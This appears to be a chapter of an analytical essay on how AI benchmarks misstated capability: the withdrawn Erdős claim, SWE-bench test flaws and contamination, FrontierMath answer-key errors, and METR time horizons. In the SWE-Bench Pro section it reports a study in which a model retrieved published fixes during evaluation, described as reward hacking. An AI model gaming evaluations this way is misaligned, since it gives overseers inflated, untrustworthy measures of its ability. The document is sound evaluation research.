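Weil's post seemed to be evidence that AI could solve open problems. Bloom's correction removed that evidence but didn't show that AI couldn't solve them. Suppose a reader had put the chance that AI would solve an open problem within a year at 20 percent, and the post raised this to 60 percent. After the withdrawal, the reader should have returned to about 20 percent. Going much lower would have required separate evidence that AI was further from solving one.

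The withdrawal did offer a little evidence of that kind, because OpenAI would probably have announced a genuinely new proof if it had one. Say the chance that it had none was 75 percent if AI would succeed within the year and 90 percent if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the reader's estimate becomes

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17

These figures are invented, but they show why the estimate should have fallen only slightly below its starting value. Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to search for papers, which barely tested whether it could prove anything new.

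One reader who commented on Marcus's essay drew a much stronger conclusion, writing that artificial general intelligence was really "Advanced General Search". That was a fair joke about the ten solutions, but it was wrong about what AI could do in mathematics. AI solved a minor problem within three months and a famous one within eight. The Decoder reported a more careful view from Tao, who saw literature search and other time-saving help as AI's most immediate use in mathematics. This was a reasonable description of the tools of the time, though newer models have since made it outdated. The disproof does not vindicate Weil's post, because a different model produced it and people had still solved the ten problems first.

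Forecasts from the period were mixed. In July 2025, before the episode, traders on the play-money market *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* put the chance at 71 percent. Traders on a smaller market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, put the chance of success before 2027 at 18 percent in late October and 13 percent in mid-December. That drop is weak evidence about the effect of the withdrawn claim, because the market had so few traders and less time remained. In late November, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, on a question written by the user isinlor (2020). Their median date for AI to solve one independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal was June 2035.

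In April 2026 Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of ten that showed how hard Erdős's questions could be. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, but was surprised when the disproof came a month later. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, had bet in March 2025 that AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the year's best by 2030, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which made sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25 percent chance. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reported that by February 2026, three months before the disproof, he expected to lose.

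## SWE-bench: a coding benchmark that erred in both directions

Each finding so far mainly understated or overstated AI capability. SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, did both. It understated capability because some of its tests rejected correct work, and overstated it because other tests accepted faulty work and models had seen some of the solutions during training. OpenAI abandoned one version in February 2026 and recommended another, then withdrew that recommendation in July.

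### How a task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). It doesn't see the developers' fix or the tests used to grade its patch.

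Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. Others already pass and must keep passing, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The developers usually wrote the first kind to confirm that their own fix worked. A benchmark needs tests that accept every correct fix and reject every wrong one, and those are much harder to write.

OpenAI knew by 2024 that some of the tests were unfair and some of the issues too vague. It hired 93 developers to help filter the tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model announcements. Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed.

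### The audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress seemed to be slowing, as the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention, and 5.1 percent had other problems.

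One of the overly strict tests came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for Pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file starts by importing the function. A model's code could produce correct diagrams and still fail with an import error because the model had chosen another name or hadn't needed a separate function.

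In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers had fixed three issues with a single change. The task described only one issue, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of Verified, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 consistently solved them, their tests can be passed, but they may be too lax.

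In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks in Verified for overly strict tests. They had two language models compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged a task only if both models judged the tests too strict. This method caught 89 percent of the tasks whose tests human reviewers had already found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4 percent of those known to be fine. It flagged 23 percent of all the tasks. On average, the top 30 systems on the leaderboard solved 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the rest.

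Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the requirements that the descriptions didn't justify. They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61 percent passed. Loosening any test will let some wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. If every newly accepted patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each system would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper bound.

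Some of the missing points were due to the evaluation setup, not the tests. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reported that models scored significantly better after upgrades to the scaffold, test environments and token limits.

### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark, but either way its training had supplied a detail that was meant to be left out of the task.

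To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original fixes exactly from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix and could have revealed part of it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The results show that each model had seen some of the solutions, but they don't measure how many points this added to its score.

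A later experiment suggests that such memories are common. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), researchers gave models a task's ID and a few parts of the issue, but no code. They reported clear evidence of leakage on more than 65 percent of Verified tasks for every model tested. On more than 18 percent, the models recalled parts of the fix or the tests. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which may partly reflect familiarity with popular software. A model that remembers a fix might also have solved the task without it.

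### The 84 percent ceiling

If no model can fairly pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score on Verified is

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6 percent

The best model scored 80.9 percent, just below this ceiling, which would explain why progress had slowed. By June 2026, however, R&D World (2026) listed four Anthropic models that had scored above it. The last column of the table below gives the smallest number of flawed tasks each model must have passed, assuming it passed all 418 others. A model that failed any of those 418 must have passed more flawed tasks than the table shows.

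| Model | Score on Verified | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 52 of 82 (63%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 of 82 (70%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 60 of 82 (73%) |

These scores don't prove memorization, though it is an obvious possible explanation. A capable model can sometimes guess what the tests require from the conventions of the surrounding code. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that required a specific arbitrary choice, such as the exact wording of an error message, yet nearly all the top systems passed them. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too pessimistic. They had described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but the ceiling treats all of them as impossible.

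According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic stated in the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had itself screened Verified and other versions of SWE-bench for memorized solutions and left suspicious tasks out of its headline scores. Such a screen can catch copied code but might miss a model that remembers only a function's name, which could be enough for the Pylint task.

The ceiling of about 84 percent was a poor forecast, since scores passed it within four months. But the jump to 95 percent may not have come entirely from better programming, because the last dozen points had to come from tasks on which a pass means little.

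### Tests that accept wrong patches

Flaws unrelated to memorization also raised scores. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed along with their fix. When they ran all of a project's tests on patches from three AI tools, 7.8 percent of the patches that had passed failed. They also generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the original fix, and judged a sample of those by hand. They estimated that weak tests had inflated the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

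Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a larger effect. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, then added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems that had previously passed, about one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and the average score fell by 14.6 points.

Some of those rejections are debatable. One Django task required changing how the software passes a password to a database program. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number, and 25 patches failed it. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably call this test too strict. They tried to remove requirements that only the original fix would meet, but the example shows how easily tests added to catch wrong patches can become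 too strict.

The two kinds of error can be added up, because strict tests affect patches that failed and weak tests affect patches that passed. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, the median system would gain 9 points from fairer tests. If it also lost the 14.6 points that Yu and colleagues found, its original score would have been about 6 points too high. If it lost Wang and colleagues' estimate of 6 points instead, the score would have been about 3 points too low. This comparison is rough, because the studies cover different sets of systems and the 9 points are an upper bound, but it shows that even the direction of the net error for these systems is unknown.

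The direction of the error is easier to guess for the highest scores. A model that scores 95 percent can have lost at most 5 points to overly strict tests, but weak tests and memorized solutions could have added more than that.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A patch can pass the tests and still need work before a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would accept it. METR's preliminary results with agents had suggested this. METR then measured how often it happens, because the slowdown in its trial of programmers was hard to reconcile with high benchmark scores.

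METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Using a basic scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38 percent of the time (±19 points). METR's reviewers examined 15 of its patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none that a project could use as it stood. They estimated that patches that passed needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original tasks had taken, so such patches could still save time.

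In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and METR didn't tell them which patches were written by humans and which by AI.

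The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

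METR doesn't interpret this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints. On the other hand, METR favored the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may have changed since. METR also found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only models that had led the field at their release. The study shows that a SWE-bench score, which is the share of issues on which a model's patch passes some tests, shouldn't be read as the share that a project would consider finished.

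One of METR's checks seems to contradict the audits. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19 percent. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than Aggarwal and Hu, who accepted any patch that passed the loosened tests. Aggarwal and Hu's 61 percent figure covers only the tasks they had flagged as too strict.

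### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be harder and less exposed to contamination. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. The original fixes average 107 lines, compared with about 17 in METR's sample of Verified. Each task comes with a written list of requirements, which should prevent surprises like the one in the Pylint task. OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026. It had found some contamination there too, but much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

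Five months later, OpenAI published an audit of Pro. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each task separately and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on about 30 percent. The problems included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, all of which can make a correct solution fail. But some tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent.

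The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, above the ceiling of about 70 percent that would apply if nobody could pass a broken task. A model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one, so some broken tasks can be passed. Weak tests are part of the reason, but probably not all of it. On the engineers' figures, a model that solved every sound task and every weakly tested one, but no other broken task, would score 100 − 34.1 + 9.4 = 75.3 percent; on the agents' figures, it would score 76.7 percent. To reach 80.3 percent, the model must also have passed some tasks with other flaws, by guessing well, remembering the answer or finding it during the test.

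Models could often find the answer because the fixes are public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's trial. In 63 percent of its successes on Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix, either online or from the project's stored history. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one, so comparisons between models had been unfair too. Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 was 69.2 percent, which shows that a single model's score also depended heavily on who ran the test and how.

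The drop was much smaller than one would expect from the 63 percent, because Opus could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Even if lookups had added 21 points to the record score, about the most that Cursor found for any model, the score without them would still be near 59 percent, more than double the score eight months earlier. Much of the rise was probably real progress, though these figures don't show how much of it came from memorization.

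Independent audits found problems on roughly the scale OpenAI reported. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35 percent of Pro tasks for overly strict tests, but they had no known good Pro tasks with which to measure its false alarms. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests and kept only 461 of the 731 tasks, rejecting 37 percent. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests in a sample of 150 Pro tasks about as often as in Verified, so Pro, the harder benchmark, did not have better tests.

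### Repairs and replacements

The most thorough repair came in October 2026 from a team at Scale AI, which maintains Pro, and Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks made up 66 percent of the original, but that doesn't mean that two thirds of the tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example so that they no longer ran a project's entire test suite. The team added missing requirements to the instructions and discarded tasks whose tests were wrong. When engineers rewrote an instruction after the main audit, a colleague who had not seen the original fix had to solve the task from the new text alone.

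The repairs confirmed that flaws in the benchmark had caused some failures. In one task, the tests expected an application to appear as "Sample", while the instructions led models to write "Sample.app". No system had passed, but all five systems tested did once the instructions said to drop the ending. The team followed up 27 repairs of this kind. In 18 of these tasks, every system had failed before the repair, and all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards.

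Other errors inflated scores. On the old version, one leading model had copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it lost are about 16 percent of the benchmark, close to the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's study. A separate repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, also blocked such leaks. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes then became failures, and only 15 failures became passes.

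V2 cuts agents off from the internet and grades each patch on a fresh copy of the project. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2 percent. Most failures on the old benchmark are therefore weak evidence of what current models can't do. The high scores are also limited evidence of ability, because the original fixes are older than the models and V2 can't prevent models from having memorized them. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 percent, but even these can't reliably rank the top four systems.

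No single benchmark had taken over SWE-bench's role by late 2026. *SWE Atlas* tests other kinds of work, including reorganizing existing code and writing tests, and found no sign that agents were reproducing the original changes verbatim. The audit for *SWEPatchTest* kept 110 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, a far better result than Pro's. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks on a computer's command line, used an audit to repair version 2.0 and release it as 2.1. It argues that benchmarks, like software, need such upkeep continuously.

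OpenAI now favors testing models on new tasks that experts write privately. This would make it harder for solutions to reach the training data, but also harder for outsiders, who found many of the flaws in SWE-bench, to examine the tests.

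## FrontierMath: a disputed score, a forecast ceiling and a faulty answer key

FrontierMath is a benchmark of new, mostly private mathematics problems written by experts. OpenAI now favors the same approach for coding tests. In June 2026, nineteen months after launching the benchmark, Epoch AI reported errors in 42 percent of its problems. By then, people had argued over the FrontierMath score of OpenAI's o3 model, and Epoch AI had used the benchmark to estimate a ceiling on what models could do.

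### Problems with exact answers

More than 60 mathematicians helped create the problems in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). A problem typically takes a specialist hours or days. Each answer is an exact object, such as a large whole number or a matrix, so a script can check it. A guess should have less than a 1 percent chance of being right. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2 percent of the problems.

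The complete first version of FrontierMath had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300 of them, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 added 50 at research level. Epoch AI published 12 problems as samples and based its scores on the others, 290 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4.

A model can think at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The grader checks only the answer, so a correct solution gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about one in 20 problems.

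### Two scores for o3

When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored below 2 percent on FrontierMath. He said o3 could get over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power spent on each answer. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured the released model's score at about 10 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap as a reason to scrutinize AI benchmarks more closely.

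The two scores came from different tests. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 on its own benchmark before the release, said that the released version was a different model. OpenAI had probably also allowed more computing power, and Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the later set of 290.

The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set kept nearly all of those problems, o3 would still have scored about 45/290, or 16 percent, even if it failed every problem added since. The rest of the gap probably comes from the model or the way it was run, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much came from each.

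In December, OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 that roughly matched what Epoch AI found. A commenter from Epoch AI's side noted on the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of at most 10 percent and one of at least 25 percent. The commenter had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, which was extremely long and showed the model catching its own mistakes fairly well. The commenter didn't know how OpenAI had reached the higher scores, but was fairly sure the public couldn't get such performance from the model.

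The 25 percent claim therefore applies only to an internal version of o3 that used a large amount of computing power. It was useful early evidence of what the technology could do with those resources, but a poor guide to the product people could use four months later.

### Who paid for the problems and who could see them

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems didn't know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems in the base set. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was to hold back. Epoch AI was still finalizing those 50 when it published the clarification in January 2025, so they couldn't have been used to check the December score.

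Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not mention that OpenAI had access to the solutions. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with contributors.

Poor disclosure does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not do so. That is weak protection, but the problems Epoch AI held back make it possible to check for training. A model that had learned the solutions should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI never received.

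Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from early 2026. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On Tier 4, where Epoch AI held back 20 problems entirely, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro also did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, solving 10 of those 20 and 5 of the other 28.

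The Tier 4 results are the opposite of what cheating would produce. The Tiers 1–3 result is less reassuring, because only 53 solutions were held back. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 25 points on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. These comparisons also used models later than o3, so they can't settle what happened with o3.

### A ceiling estimated from repeated runs

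By October 2025, the best single run on Tiers 1–3 had solved 29 percent of the problems. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wanted to know how many more were "within reach", meaning that some current model could solve them at least occasionally. His analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), began with 32 runs of GPT-5. He counted how many problems the model had solved at least once after a given number of runs.

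| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If this continued, the next doubling would add about half a point and later ones nothing, so Burnham put GPT-5's limit below 50 percent. As a check, he gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

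He then pooled these runs with 95 others from various models. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 that no other system had. He extrapolated from its 16 runs in the same way, which suggested that more attempts would add 6 percentage points, and GPT-5 might add another 1. Burnham allowed a further 6 for all other models, which he said was a guess. The total came to 70 percent.

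Some of the remaining 30 percent would be faulty problems. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7 percent of the benchmark had errors, and by October it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent. To be cautious, Burnham assumed that 10 percent was faulty. That left 20 percent of the benchmark as sound problems probably too hard for any current model.

The estimate of faulty problems turned out to be far too low. Running a model many times can separate problems it rarely solves from problems it practically never solves, but it can't show why the model never solves them. If GPT-5 has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If it fails all 32, the problem may be too hard for it, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case even a perfect mathematician would fail. The extra 100 attempts could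 not distinguish between these explanations either.

The later audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. At most ten of those were public samples, so at least 118 were among the 290 problems that Burnham used, of which 125 remained unsolved. If no model could pass a faulty problem, at most seven of the 125 were sound problems that no model had solved. That assumption is probably too strict, because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem. Even so, the faulty answer key probably accounts for most of the apparent limit on what models could solve.

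On the same assumption, GPT-5's 46 percent after 32 runs corresponds to about 80 percent of the sound problems. This overturns the finding that models could solve less than 70 percent, if it is read as a claim about mathematical ability. The finding may still have been right about how many problems the models could pass with the uncorrected answer key. Burnham stated his assumption about errors, so it is easy to see which number to replace.

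### How AI helped find the errors

An early second review of 35 problems had already found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*. Two wrong answers in 35 is about 6 percent, close to the published estimate of 5 percent. If the six problems with missing assumptions were separate from those two, 8 of the 35 were flawed, or 23 percent, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 percent.

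In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. The grader for one had been rejecting correct answers, and regrading old runs gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated, as was one of the public samples. Several models had correctly answered the public sample as written and been marked wrong.

In May, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and had people check them before it changed any scores. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent, leaving 338 in the benchmark. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published the next month, also combined AI agents with human reviewers.

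An AI audit of this kind was hardly possible when the benchmark was new, because a model that solves 2 percent of the problems can't detect errors in the answer key. The errors also had little effect on scores then. Under the scoring formula given earlier, a model that fails all the faulty problems loses less than one percentage point if it solves 2 percent of the sound ones, but 34 points if it solves 80 percent.

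Using AI to correct a test of AI carries some risk. Reviewers who start from problems that models fail will find many cases where the key marked a correct answer wrong. They are less likely to notice a wrong key that matches a common model error, or a problem that models solve by an unintended shortcut. Human review reduces the risk of accepting a bad correction, but it can't catch an error that nobody flagged. Scores on version 2 could therefore be slightly too high. Epoch AI's later benchmark of open Erdős problems avoids the issue by requiring formal proofs instead of answers.

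### The same models on both versions

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores on version 2 were "higher across the board" and that rankings were similar. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, led with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. To separate the effect of the correction from progress in AI, we need a model that Epoch AI tested on both versions.

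GPT-5.4 Pro offers the best available comparison between versions 1 and 2. Its version 1 scores come from Epoch AI, and The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, lists its version 2 scores. Version 2 kept the prompt, tools and one-million-token limit that had applied to version 1 since November 2025, so the settings should match. One possible difference is that Epoch AI first tested the model before its release. For GPT-5 Pro, the version 1 score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the version 2 score from its *GPT-5 Pro* page. This comparison is less reliable because Epoch AI ran the first test before raising the token limit tenfold.

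The last column below shows what each model would have scored on version 1 if it had solved sound problems at its version 2 rate and failed every faulty one. Faulty problems made up 43 percent of Tiers 1–3 and 38 percent of Tier 4.

| Model and tier | Version 1 | Version 2 | Predicted for version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 38% | 59% | 36% |
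| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 13% | 20% | 12% |

The predictions are close, so faulty problems alone could explain nearly all of the increase. One reported result fits less well. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35 percent on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5 percent after it. The same calculation predicts an earlier score of 45 percent. Chance could account for a difference of that size because the tier has fewer than 50 problems, and the agency took its figures from several secondary sources.

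The first row is also some evidence against the suspicion of cheating. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. A model that had memorized them would have repeated the key's wrong answers and been marked correct on the faulty problems. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have passed only about 6 percent of the faulty problems, if the corrected problems are about as hard as the rest.

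The correction also changes how the two o3 scores look. Epoch AI's *o3* page now lists the released model at 33 percent, apparently on Tiers 1–3 of version 2. That would be about 19 percent on version 1, roughly midway between the 10 percent that Epoch AI first measured and OpenAI's 25. The larger token limit may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's own score, which critics had treated as inflated, was also based on problems from before the correction. It may therefore have understated the ability of OpenAI's internal version of o3, which could probably solve more than a quarter of the sound problems.

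### Level, trend and ranking

GPT-5.4 Pro failed fewer than one in five of the corrected problems, but its record score of 50 percent on version 1 would have suggested to a forecaster in early 2026 that the best models failed half the problems in Tiers 1–3.

The trend would have been misleading too. If models can't pass faulty problems, scores on version 1 of Tiers 1–3 can't go above about 57 percent. Fable 5's 87 percent on version 2 corresponds to about 50 percent on version 1, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro's score a few months earlier. The forecaster would have seen progress stop and might have taken this as support for a limit near Burnham's estimate.

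Epoch AI had earlier projected that a model would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026. No model could have done so on version 1 without passing many faulty problems, but on version 2 GPT-5.4 Pro was already well above that score early in the year. Burnham had also suggested checking whether future gains came from problems that models had solved before, which would indicate better reliability, or from new ones, which would indicate a real advance in capability. Because most of the unsolved problems were probably faulty, that check would have made almost any progress look like better reliability.

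Someone who compared the old record with the new one in June would have made the opposite mistake. On Tiers 1–3, the best score Epoch AI had announced for GPT-5.4 Pro was 50 percent, and Fable 5's was 87 percent. About 32 points of that 37-point rise came from the correction and 5 from a better model. On Tier 4, the score rose 50 points, about 21 from the correction and 29 from a better model. Progress on the hardest problems was therefore fast even after allowing for the correction. By late 2026, the best Tier 4 score listed on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page was 100 percent.

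The rankings were the most reliable result from version 1. If every model fails nearly all the faulty problems, each score shrinks by the same proportion and the order stays the same. The gaps between models also shrink, which makes models with similar scores harder to rank. Correcting the answer key doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test. On Tier 4 of version 2, GPT-5 scores 22 percent and GPT-5 Pro 20 percent, a difference of one problem out of 41.

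## METR's time horizons and the forecasts built on them

METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of programmers, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" corresponds to an amount of human work, which a FrontierMath score doesn't. Forecasters use its growth to estimate when AI could take over software development. Critics have disputed almost every step of the method and METR has changed its estimates several times, but nobody has overturned the finding that horizons on such tasks have grown exponentially.

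### How METR calculates a horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays specialists to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives very slow attempts less weight. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

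log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable model has a higher α, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

METR first measured GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two horizons imply a β of about 0.56, so near the 50 percent horizon, GPT-5's success rate drops by about 14 percentage points each time the task length doubles.

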